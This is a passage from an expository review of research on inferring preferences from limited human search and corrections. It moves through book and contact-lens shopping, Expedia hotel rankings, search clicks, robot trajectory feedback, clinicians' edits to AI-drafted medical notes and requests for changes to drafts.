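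This range is suspiciously narrow, given how many buyers returned. Fixed-sample search would explain the same visits at any search cost between 50 cents and $1. But the width of the range depends on how sure buyers are assumed to be of their initial beliefs, because a less certain buyer would learn more from each price. The working paper also estimated each person's search costs from several purchases, and the estimates were only slightly more consistent under fixed-sample search than under learning.

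A second test in the 2012 article doesn't depend on returns. Under any kind of sequential search, a low price at the first shop should make people less likely to visit another. Among buyers who visited only Amazon or only Barnes & Noble, the shop they visited was at least as cheap as the other 64% of the time. Among those who visited both, the first shop was at least as cheap as the second 62% of the time. The gap could easily be due to chance, so the first price seems to have had little effect on whether people kept searching.

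Sullivan objects that cheap shops may also be worse, which would give people a reason to keep searching despite the low price. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between Amazon and Barnes & Noble. But De los Santos and colleagues also compared each price with the same shop's average price for the same book, which keeps the shop's quality constant. An unusually high price still didn't make people significantly more likely to look elsewhere.

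The prices are a more serious problem. The records contain a price only when someone bought the book. For the other shops a buyer visited, the researchers used the most recent price that anyone in the panel had paid there, which was 11 days old on average. So if a buyer left the first shop and bought elsewhere, the first shop's price is a guess. These are the cases in which a high price should have mattered, and errors in the guesses would make its effect harder to detect.

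Sullivan favors a sequential search model for contact lenses, partly because shoppers have no obvious reason to commit to a second visit before seeing the first shop. Shoppers also tended to start with the retailer they had used before. Among those who visited both leading retailers, previous customers of 1-800 Contacts went there first 58% of the time, compared with 46% for previous customers of Vision Direct. Sullivan argues that this contradicts fixed-sample search, in which the order doesn't matter. But someone who has already decided to visit both shops might still start with the familiar one out of habit. De los Santos and colleagues suggest that book buyers might plan two visits because, after finding the right book, they can paste its ISBN into another shop's search box with almost no effort.

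The eBay records fit neither theory well. People began with broad searches, then added words and sorted by price, and they often returned to items they had already seen. They seem to have first worked out what they wanted and then looked for a good deal. A theory about when to accept a price describes only the search for a deal.

These records conflict with the laboratory finding that people were more likely to stop searching after they found something good. Dean concludes that satisficing explains behavior reasonably well in the laboratory and that fixed search explains it better on the web, but warns that the book data don't "have a lot of power". The laboratory evidence deserves more weight because the experimenters knew every value the participants could have found. The differences in book prices were also small, so buyers may have had little reason to react to them.

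### One shop and two prices

Even if we don't know why someone stopped, it matters whether they knew about the alternatives. Suppose shop A sells a box of contact lenses for $30 and shop B sells the same box for $25. A buyer visits only A's website and buys the lenses there. Let a and b be the value in dollars that the buyer places on dealing with each shop, apart from the price. A learner that assumes the buyer considered both shops will infer that

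a − 30 ≥ b − 25, so a − b ≥ 5

It implies that the buyer would pay at least $5 more to buy from shop A than from shop B. This could be true if A delivers faster or has earned the buyer's trust. But if the buyer didn't know B's price, the purchase isn't evidence of which shop they prefer.

Data from more buyers won't correct the error. Suppose buyers like the two shops equally (a = b), but 80% look only at A, while the other 20% look at both and choose according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.4 per dollar. About 12% of those who compare the shops choose A by mistake, so A makes 82% of all sales. A learner that knows β but assumes everyone compared the shops will infer that buyers have a preference for A worth about $8.86.

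The error grows if the learner also has to estimate β. Suppose B cuts its price to $20. Only 2% of the people who compare the shops now choose A, but most buyers never see the new price, so A's share of sales falls only from 82% to 80%. The learner therefore estimates β at about 0.027, which implies that buyers barely care about price. To account for A's high sales, it then assigns buyers a liking for A worth about $63, more than twice the price of the lenses, when the true value is zero.

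De los Santos and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they fitted two models to 173 book purchases. The first model included the buyers' limited search, and the second assumed that every buyer knew the prices at all the shops. The estimated effect of price was between a fifth and a half as large in the second model as in the first, depending on the buyer's income. The first model implied that a 1% price rise at Amazon would reduce Amazon's sales of *The Da Vinci Code* by 1.9%, compared with 0.5% in the second.

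The second model also gave Amazon a higher score for everything other than price. We can convert these scores to dollars by dividing them by the effect of price for middle-income buyers. Before adjusting for other household characteristics, Amazon's advantage over the smallest group of shops is about $8 in the first model and $23 in the second. The estimates are imprecise because the sample is small, but the errors go in the direction the example predicts.

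Visiting only one shop can also reflect a preference for it rather than ignorance. In Sullivan's model, people visit so few retailers mainly because they have lasting tastes for particular ones. Removing these tastes from a simulation reduced the share of searches involving only one retailer from 84% to 39%, while halving the cost of searching reduced it only to 75%. The estimated median cost of visiting another website was 74 cents. A simpler version of the model, without lasting tastes or loyalty to the last shop used, put this cost at $13.85 because it included few other reasons for visiting so few shops.

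However, Sullivan assumes that people already know every retailer's price and visit a website only to learn about other things, such as delivery times. The model therefore can't represent a buyer who doesn't know that B charges $25. If such buyers exist, the model may treat their ignorance as a taste for A, as the learner in the example does.

Sullivan defends the assumption by pointing out that prices rarely changed and that everyone in the sample had bought lenses before. But people began 85% of their searches at the same retailer as last time, so many may have had little experience of the others. Sullivan also finds that people were more likely to start with a retailer that was relatively cheap for their brand. This suggests that some did know the prices, but the effect was small and not quite statistically significant.

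People who visited more than one retailer provide better evidence of real tastes. In 43% of these searches, the person didn't choose the cheapest retailer they had visited. Some may have missed the lower price, but it seems unlikely that all did. People who compare shops may differ from those who don't, though, so we can't use this figure to estimate how many of the others would stay with their usual shop if they knew the prices. An experiment could test this by showing buyers another retailer's price at checkout and counting how many leave.

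### When the order of the list is random

The owner of a website can change what people examine without changing the products. The travel site Expedia did this between November 2012 and June 2013 by listing hotels in a random order for about 30% of the searches in a public data set. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analysed 51,510 of these randomised searches. The lists had 26 hotels on average, but people opened the pages of only 1.14 hotels, and 8% made a booking. (The sample includes only searches in which the person opened at least one hotel's page.)

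Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top increased its chance of a click by 1.8 percentage points, or about 40% of the average, and its chance of a booking by about 38% of the average. Expedia had ordered the hotels at random, so these differences can't be due to better hotels appearing higher up.

*The Power of Rankings*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that a hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it after clicking. The model of bounded search would predict this if position affects which hotels people examine but not how much they like them. The effect of position also resembles the effect of location in the three-second snack experiment, but here people had no time limit.

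Greminger found that a higher position in the list added more clicks and bookings for cheaper hotels than for expensive ones with similar features, and more for generally popular hotels than for less popular ones. So the hotels that lose the most customers at the bottom of a list tend to be ones people would have liked. If the order never changes, a learner that infers preferences from bookings will underrate these hotels.

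It might seem that the learner could solve this by counting only the hotels people clicked on as the searched set. But Expedia's list already shows each hotel's price, star rating and review score. Someone may have read about ten hotels, rejected nine on price and clicked on one. The records don't show how far down the list people scrolled, so the learner can't distinguish a hotel that the person rejected from one they never reached. (Search engines that treat clicks as corrections have the same difficulty.)

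People may also ignore the bottom of a list because they expect the best options to be at the top. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* reports experiments with real incentives in which both this belief and the effort of searching influenced what people examined. Randomising the order for a short time doesn't separate the two, because people who don't know the order is random will still trust the top of the list. The difference matters when a site changes its ranking. If effort stops people from looking further, making the list easier to scroll should help them find better options, but if they trust the ranking, they may not scroll any further.

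*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) describes a more recent field experiment that hid Amazon's own brands from shoppers on its website. The shoppers switched to similar products, but they didn't search any harder and were no more likely to shop at other retailers. Perhaps they were satisficing and stopped because the substitutes were good enough, or perhaps they habitually searched a certain amount whatever they found. Hiding products that have no close substitute would better distinguish these explanations.

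## Studies of people correcting working systems

Coactive learning assumes that a person's correction is usually better than the system's proposal. Browsing records show what people bought, but they don't test this assumption because nobody scored the product a site proposed against the one the shopper picked. Researchers have tested it, or come close, with people who corrected search rankings, robot movements and medical notes. Often someone other than the corrector judged whether the correction was an improvement.

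### Turning clicks into corrections

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the assumption in their 2012 paper, using records from an earlier experiment in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer the same 10 questions. Five questions required finding information, and the other five required finding a particular page. On average, a student entered 2.2 queries per question and clicked on 1.8 results.

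Shivaswamy and Joachims built the corrected rankings from the students' clicks, and the students never edited a ranking themselves. The researchers started with the results of a student's first query and put at the top everything the student had clicked on while working on that question, including results of later queries. Suppose the first query returned A, B, C and D, and the student clicked on C, reworded the query and clicked on a new page, N. The corrected ranking would start with C and N, followed by A, B and D.

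Five other students then ranked all the results that each searcher had come across for a question. The researchers converted these ranks into relevance scores from 0 to 5, and scored a whole ranking by adding up

relevance / log(position + 1)

over its first ten results, so that a relevant page counts for more near the top. The corrected ranking scored higher than the original on about 60% of queries and lower on about 10%. On the remaining 30% the scores were equal, mostly because the correction had changed nothing. Leaving out the ties, about six in seven corrections were improvements.

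The assessors, not the searchers, gave these scores. Their scores seem a reasonable substitute for the searchers' own when a question has a right answer, and the assessors knew the answers to the questions about finding a page. But the result shows only that people tend to click on pages that others consider relevant. A searcher in a hurry might prefer a short page to the thorough one that the assessors ranked first. Searchers also have to click on a result before they can read the page, so some clicks were probably wrong guesses.

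The result supports the bounded reading, but the study doesn't estimate α, the fraction of the possible gain that a correction achieves. The assessors ranked only pages that the searcher had come across, and the best possible ranking might contain pages that no student found.

### Would any click have done?

Moving a result to the top can improve a ranking even if the choice of result is arbitrary. With the formula above, moving one result up raises the score exactly when its relevance exceeds a weighted average of the relevance of the results it overtakes. When the fifth result moves to first place, the top result gets 60% of the weight, the second 21%, the third 11% and the fourth 7%. So whether a correction helps depends mainly on whether the clicked page is more relevant than the page it displaces from first place.

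Moving up an arbitrary result can only worsen a perfect ranking or leave its score the same, but it can only improve a ranking that is exactly backwards. In the experiment, about a third of the students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order, another third saw them with the first two swapped, and the rest saw the normal order. If Google's order was roughly right, nearly any click on a reversed list would have produced an improvement, and the overall figure of 60% is higher as a result.

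Shivaswamy and Joachims report that improvements significantly outnumbered failures (p < 0.0001), but their test only rejects the hypothesis that the two were equally likely. Arbitrary clicks on a reversed list would not produce equal numbers of each, so the test can't rule out that the clicks were arbitrary.

The normal lists are a fairer test. Shivaswamy and Joachims plot the gains separately for each of the three kinds of list and find that the corrections were reliable for all three. Arbitrary moves would usually damage a good ranking, so this is decent evidence that the students were choosing well.

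The evidence would be stronger if each search had involved only one query. A student who rewords a query has probably been disappointed by the first set of results, so even an arbitrary result from the second set might have been an improvement. To find out how much the students' judgement contributed, one could replace each click with a random result from the same list and see how often the corrected ranking still scores higher. Shivaswamy and Joachims don't report such a comparison.

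### How the ranking shapes the searched set

A search engine's ranking affects which corrections people can make to it. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* cites eye-tracking studies in which people usually read results from top to bottom and were less likely to look at the result just below their click than the one just above it. A click on the third result is therefore reasonable evidence that the person preferred it to the first two, but weak evidence that they preferred it to the fourth.

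This makes it harder to learn from clicks in the way the 2012 paper proposed. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) showed that existing coactive algorithms could be unstable when clicks were biased and noisy. A small example shows one way this can happen.

Suppose a query has two results, A and B, and A is better. When A is second, 45% of people click on it. When B is second, 5% click on it by mistake. A click on the first result leaves the ranking unchanged, so the system learns only from clicks on the second. While A is on top, the system therefore learns only from mistaken clicks. Each mistake puts B on top, where it stays until somebody clicks on A. If each result has its own feature, the preference perceptron will show B first in about 10% of searches, however long it runs.

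The regret theorem allows this, because the mistaken clicks count as slack.

One solution is to toss a coin before each search to decide which result goes first, and to learn only from clicks on the lower one. In the example, A's lead over B then grows by an average of 0.2 clicks per search (half of 45% minus half of 5%). After 1,000 searches, A is about 200 clicks ahead, and a few mistakes no longer matter. The disadvantage is that half the people see the worse result first.

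FairPairs, the method in *Minimally Invasive Randomization*, groups neighbouring search results across a whole page into pairs, swaps each pair with 50% probability, and treats a click on the lower result as a vote for it over the upper one. It uses only these clicks because people who reach the lower result have probably seen the upper one too, so both options were probably in the set they searched.

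The 2013 paper added slightly altered rankings to coactive learning and proved bounds on the resulting regret. Its algorithm did substantially better than existing ones on benchmarks and in a study with users of a live search engine. This was an early sign that coactive learning needs some control over what people see, as well as a record of their responses.

Small changes don't extend the searched set very far, though. FairPairs moves each result by at most one place, so it can correct the order of two adjacent results that people already look at, but they still won't see a good page in fiftieth place. A fully random order, like the one Expedia used for some of its hotel searches, gives that page a chance of being seen but also shows people many poor results.

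### Teaching a robot to carry groceries

People can also correct a machine directly. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), users taught a two-armed robot called Baxter how to move items at a grocery checkout. How the robot should move depends on the item. It should keep eggs upright and close to the table, and keep a knife away from people. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to household tasks on another robot, the PR2.

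Users could correct Baxter in two ways. They could watch simulations of several movements, starting with the robot's top choice, and click on the first one that was better. This is satisficing, with the robot's top choice as the threshold. Or they could take hold of the arm and change its position at one point along the path.

Jain and colleagues give a good reason for including the second method, which lets the user move the arm to produce a movement that isn't on the list. Sometimes the movements near the top of the list are all bad but in the right order, so the user has nothing better to click on. With clicking alone, the search would stop there, as it did in the three-draft example when the person never found the best draft.

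Five people with no connection to the project each trained a Baxter robot on 10 tasks until they were satisfied with its top choice. Each task took them 5.5 minutes on average, with about three clicks and two physical corrections. They used physical corrections more on the difficult tasks. The robot's movements improved as people made more corrections, and after about five corrections the movements were better than those of a system trained on an expert's ratings.

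In this study, the users did rate the final movements, from 1 to 5, both for the robot they had trained and for the robots the others had trained. The paper reports an average difference of 0.6 between the two kinds of rating and concludes that tastes varied only slightly. But that average doesn't account for which rating was higher. In the paper's table, three users preferred their own results, while the other two rated other people's results higher (4.0 compared with 3.8, and 3.7 compared with 3.0). When this is taken into account, users rated their own results only 0.24 higher on average.

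The user with the ratings of 3.7 and 3.0 had stopped because they were satisfied, yet other people had found movements that this user liked better. Limited search would explain this, since a person can't compare their result with movements they have never seen. However, the ratings varied a lot between tasks, and with only five users the difference could easily be chance. The ratings also apply to the end of training, so we can't tell from them how often a single correction was an improvement.

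A separate test compared four ways of choosing movements, using thousands of movements that experts had rated from 1 to 5. Each score below is the top-ranked movement's rating divided by the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a path and ignore preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Follow preferences written by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
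| Treat each correction as the best movement | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Treat each correction as an improvement | 0.89 | 0.85 |

On the grocery tasks, the learner that treated corrections as optimal did hardly better than a planner that ignored preferences. Jain and colleagues explain that this learner accumulates contradictory examples. Suppose a user replaces the first movement with a second, and later replaces the second with a third. Under the optimal reading, the first correction implies that the second movement is better than the third, and the later correction implies the opposite. The corrections are consistent under the bounded reading, because the user has improved the movement twice.

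The two learners also used different training procedures, so their assumptions about corrections may not explain the whole gap. However, the researchers chose one of the losing learner's settings with hindsight, which helped that learner. The experts' ratings are a more serious limitation. Two of the five Baxter users gave low scores to the system trained on the expert's ratings, which suggests that their tastes differed from the expert's.

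Jain and colleagues also varied what people had to choose from. In one version, the person watched the robot's highest-ranked movements and clicked on the first improvement. In another, they watched the top five and picked the best, and in a third, they picked the best of five random movements. The robot needed fewer rounds in the first two versions than in the third. So taking the first improvement from a well-chosen list can teach the robot better than picking the best of a random one.

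The paper also says that in all three versions the robot "eventually learns the user's preferences". This claim is stronger than the theorem, which guarantees good movements on average but not the right weights.

### Clinicians who know more than the system

So far, people have overlooked options that the system could have found. But a doctor editing a machine's notes may have an advantage over the system, because the doctor knows things about the patient that it doesn't.

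*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed edits to notes from an AI product that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the record. Thedata covered 30,000 visits in the United States between 2023 and 2026, across more than 50 specialties. The researchers looked at the section where the clinician gives a diagnosis and treatment plan, and estimated that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the system's input didn't support. For example, a clinician might have noticed something during the examination without saying it aloud, or read a laboratory result after the visit.

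The estimate is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and a researcher then reviewed 20 random visits and judged that 80% were correctly flagged. Multiplying the two gives 45.6%. If all 20 were flagged notes, a sample this small is compatible with anything from about a third to a little over half. The calculation also leaves out any unsupported edits that the model missed. It counts notes rather than edits, so it includes a note with nine supported changes and one unsupported change.

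An unsupported edit can improve a note and still teach the system something harmful. Suppose that after 30% of visits of a certain kind, the clinician adds "low potassium" to the note because a blood test showed it. The system has access to the conversation but not the test. If it learns to imitate the edited notes, it will write "low potassium" in 30% of its notes for these visits, with no information about which patients have it. Of those entries, 70% will be wrong, so 21% of all notes for these visits will contain a false result.

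Learning from comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Say that adding the diagnosis is worth 1 if it is true and −5 if it is false. For a patient who has low potassium, the edited note is better than the draft by 1, and the learner is right to conclude that the clinician preferred it. But if the learner then adds the diagnosis to every note from a similar visit, the average change in value is

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 5 = −3.2

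The bounded reading is correct for the patient the clinician is treating, but it is a mistake to apply it to other patients when the comparison depended on a test result the learner never saw. More edits won't fix this mistake, because each will be a real improvement for its own patient.

Jeong and colleagues therefore classify edits before training on them, using three distinctions:

- **Clinical or non-clinical:** whether the edit changes the medical content, for example by correcting an error, filling a gap or making a diagnosis less certain, or only the wording and layout.
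- **Grounded or ungrounded:** whether the material the system had supports a clinical change.
- **Global or personal:** whether most clinicians would want the change, or it reflects the habits of one person or group.

Suppose a clinician corrects a dose that the system misheard, adds a blood result and turns a paragraph into bullet points. Only the dose correction would clearly help improve a system that many people share. The change to bullet points would help a system that serves only this clinician.

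### Training on filtered edits

Real edits to medical notes are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues built a dataset that others could use. They took records of 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database, and had three small language models summarise each stay from the patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts, first to match the medical content of the clinician's actual summary and then to match its style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable.

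The researchers trained each model to imitate the edited summaries, then measured how closely the medical terms in its new summaries matched those in the clinicians' own. They also scored the new summaries for accuracy against the earlier notes.

| Model | Match with clinician's terms, before and after training | Accuracy from 1 to 5, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
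| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

After training on edits, the summaries were more like what clinicians write, but partly because they included the kinds of facts that clinicians had access to and the models didn't. The middle column alone therefore makes the training look successful.

In the next experiment, GPT-5.5 labelled each edit, and the researchers undid the unsupported ones. Training on the filtered summaries preserved much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. The more of these edits they undid, the better the notes supported the new summaries, while the match with the clinicians' summaries hardly changed.

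Nurse practitioners who reviewed 10 hospital stays found the same pattern. In 80% of cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the summary from the model trained on unfiltered edits. When the training data excluded unsupported edits, the trained model was at least as good as the original in 90% of cases. Excluding personal edits too lowered this to 60%, but raised the share of cases in which the trained model was strictly better from 30% to 50%. Ten hospital stays are too few to draw conclusions from these differences between the filters.

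The filter is also less reliable at recognising personal edits than at judging whether the notes supported a change. For one of the models, its labels agreed with clinicians' judgements about the notes on 78% of edits. It agreed with experts about whether an edit was personal on 13 of 25, and the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. Two of the models matched the clinicians' summaries better when the edits labelled as personal were kept, so some of those edits probably contained lessons useful to everyone.

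This experiment isolates the problem of missing information, but it is a poor model of limited search. GPT-5.5 could copy from a clinician's finished summary, so it could add everything the draft had left out. Its edits roughly doubled the average length of Gemma's summaries, from 192 words to 369, and nearly tripled that of Qwen's, from 107 to 305. A doctor with another patient waiting would probably change much less. A model trained on that doctor's edits would have fewer invented details to copy, but it would also learn less about what the drafts were missing.

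The 30,000 real visits also don't show how much the clinicians improved their notes, since the researchers classified the changes without rating the notes before and after. According to Jeong and colleagues, earlier studies of clinicians' edits mostly count the changes and sort them by content. A count of edits can't confirm that a doctor who adds a test result is usually right, though that is a reasonable assumption. A heavily edited note might have started out bad, or the clinician might just dislike the system's style.

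### Asking for changes

Many people ask the system to change a draft instead of editing it themselves. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, collected 12,298 such requests from conversations with ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025. The drafts were most often code, then documents, and also included translations and emails. For each conversation in the test set, eight language models read everything before the request and made five guesses at what the person would ask for.

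The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, included the right request among its five guesses 47% of the time, compared with 17% for a fixed list of five popular requests. It succeeded 57% of the time when the request contained no new information, as when someone asks for a shorter text, but only 18% of the time when the request added some. In one case, a user had asked for an email proposing a training session, then wanted to add that it could take place at the team's regular Monday meeting, which had not come up earlier in the conversation.

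These figures imply that about a quarter of the requests contained new information. This share isn't comparable with the estimate for medical notes, which counts any note with at least one unsupported edit, but in both cases a learner needs to distinguish preferences from new facts. A request to shorten an email may reveal a general preference for short emails. A request to mention the Monday meeting reveals a fact about this team, and a system that learned to mention Monday meetings in other people's emails would be inventing details.

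Kikuta included only conversations in which someone asked for a change, so we can't use the data to estimate how often people accept a flawed draft. To find out, researchers could plant known errors in drafts and count how many went uncorrected, much as Wang and colleagues counted the robot failures that people missed. They could also give some drafts a weak structure, which people might be less likely to notice than a wrong date.

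Kikuta aims to show the guesses as clickable suggestions, which would save people typing. Kikuta found that a system could be more accurate by withholding suggestions when its confidence was low. A filter that hid 72% of the best model's sets of suggestions raised the success rate among those shown from 47% to 62%.

Suggestions like these could also help people consider changes they would otherwise miss, but the benchmark can't measure that benefit because it counts a guess as correct only if the person went on to ask for the same thing. A suggestion to reorganise a report counts as a failure if the person never thought of it, even if they would have been delighted by it. A model trained to do well on this benchmark would learn to predict the changes people already think of. Once the suggestions are shown, clicks on them have the same problem as clicks on search results, because people will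 choose from the list the system gave them.
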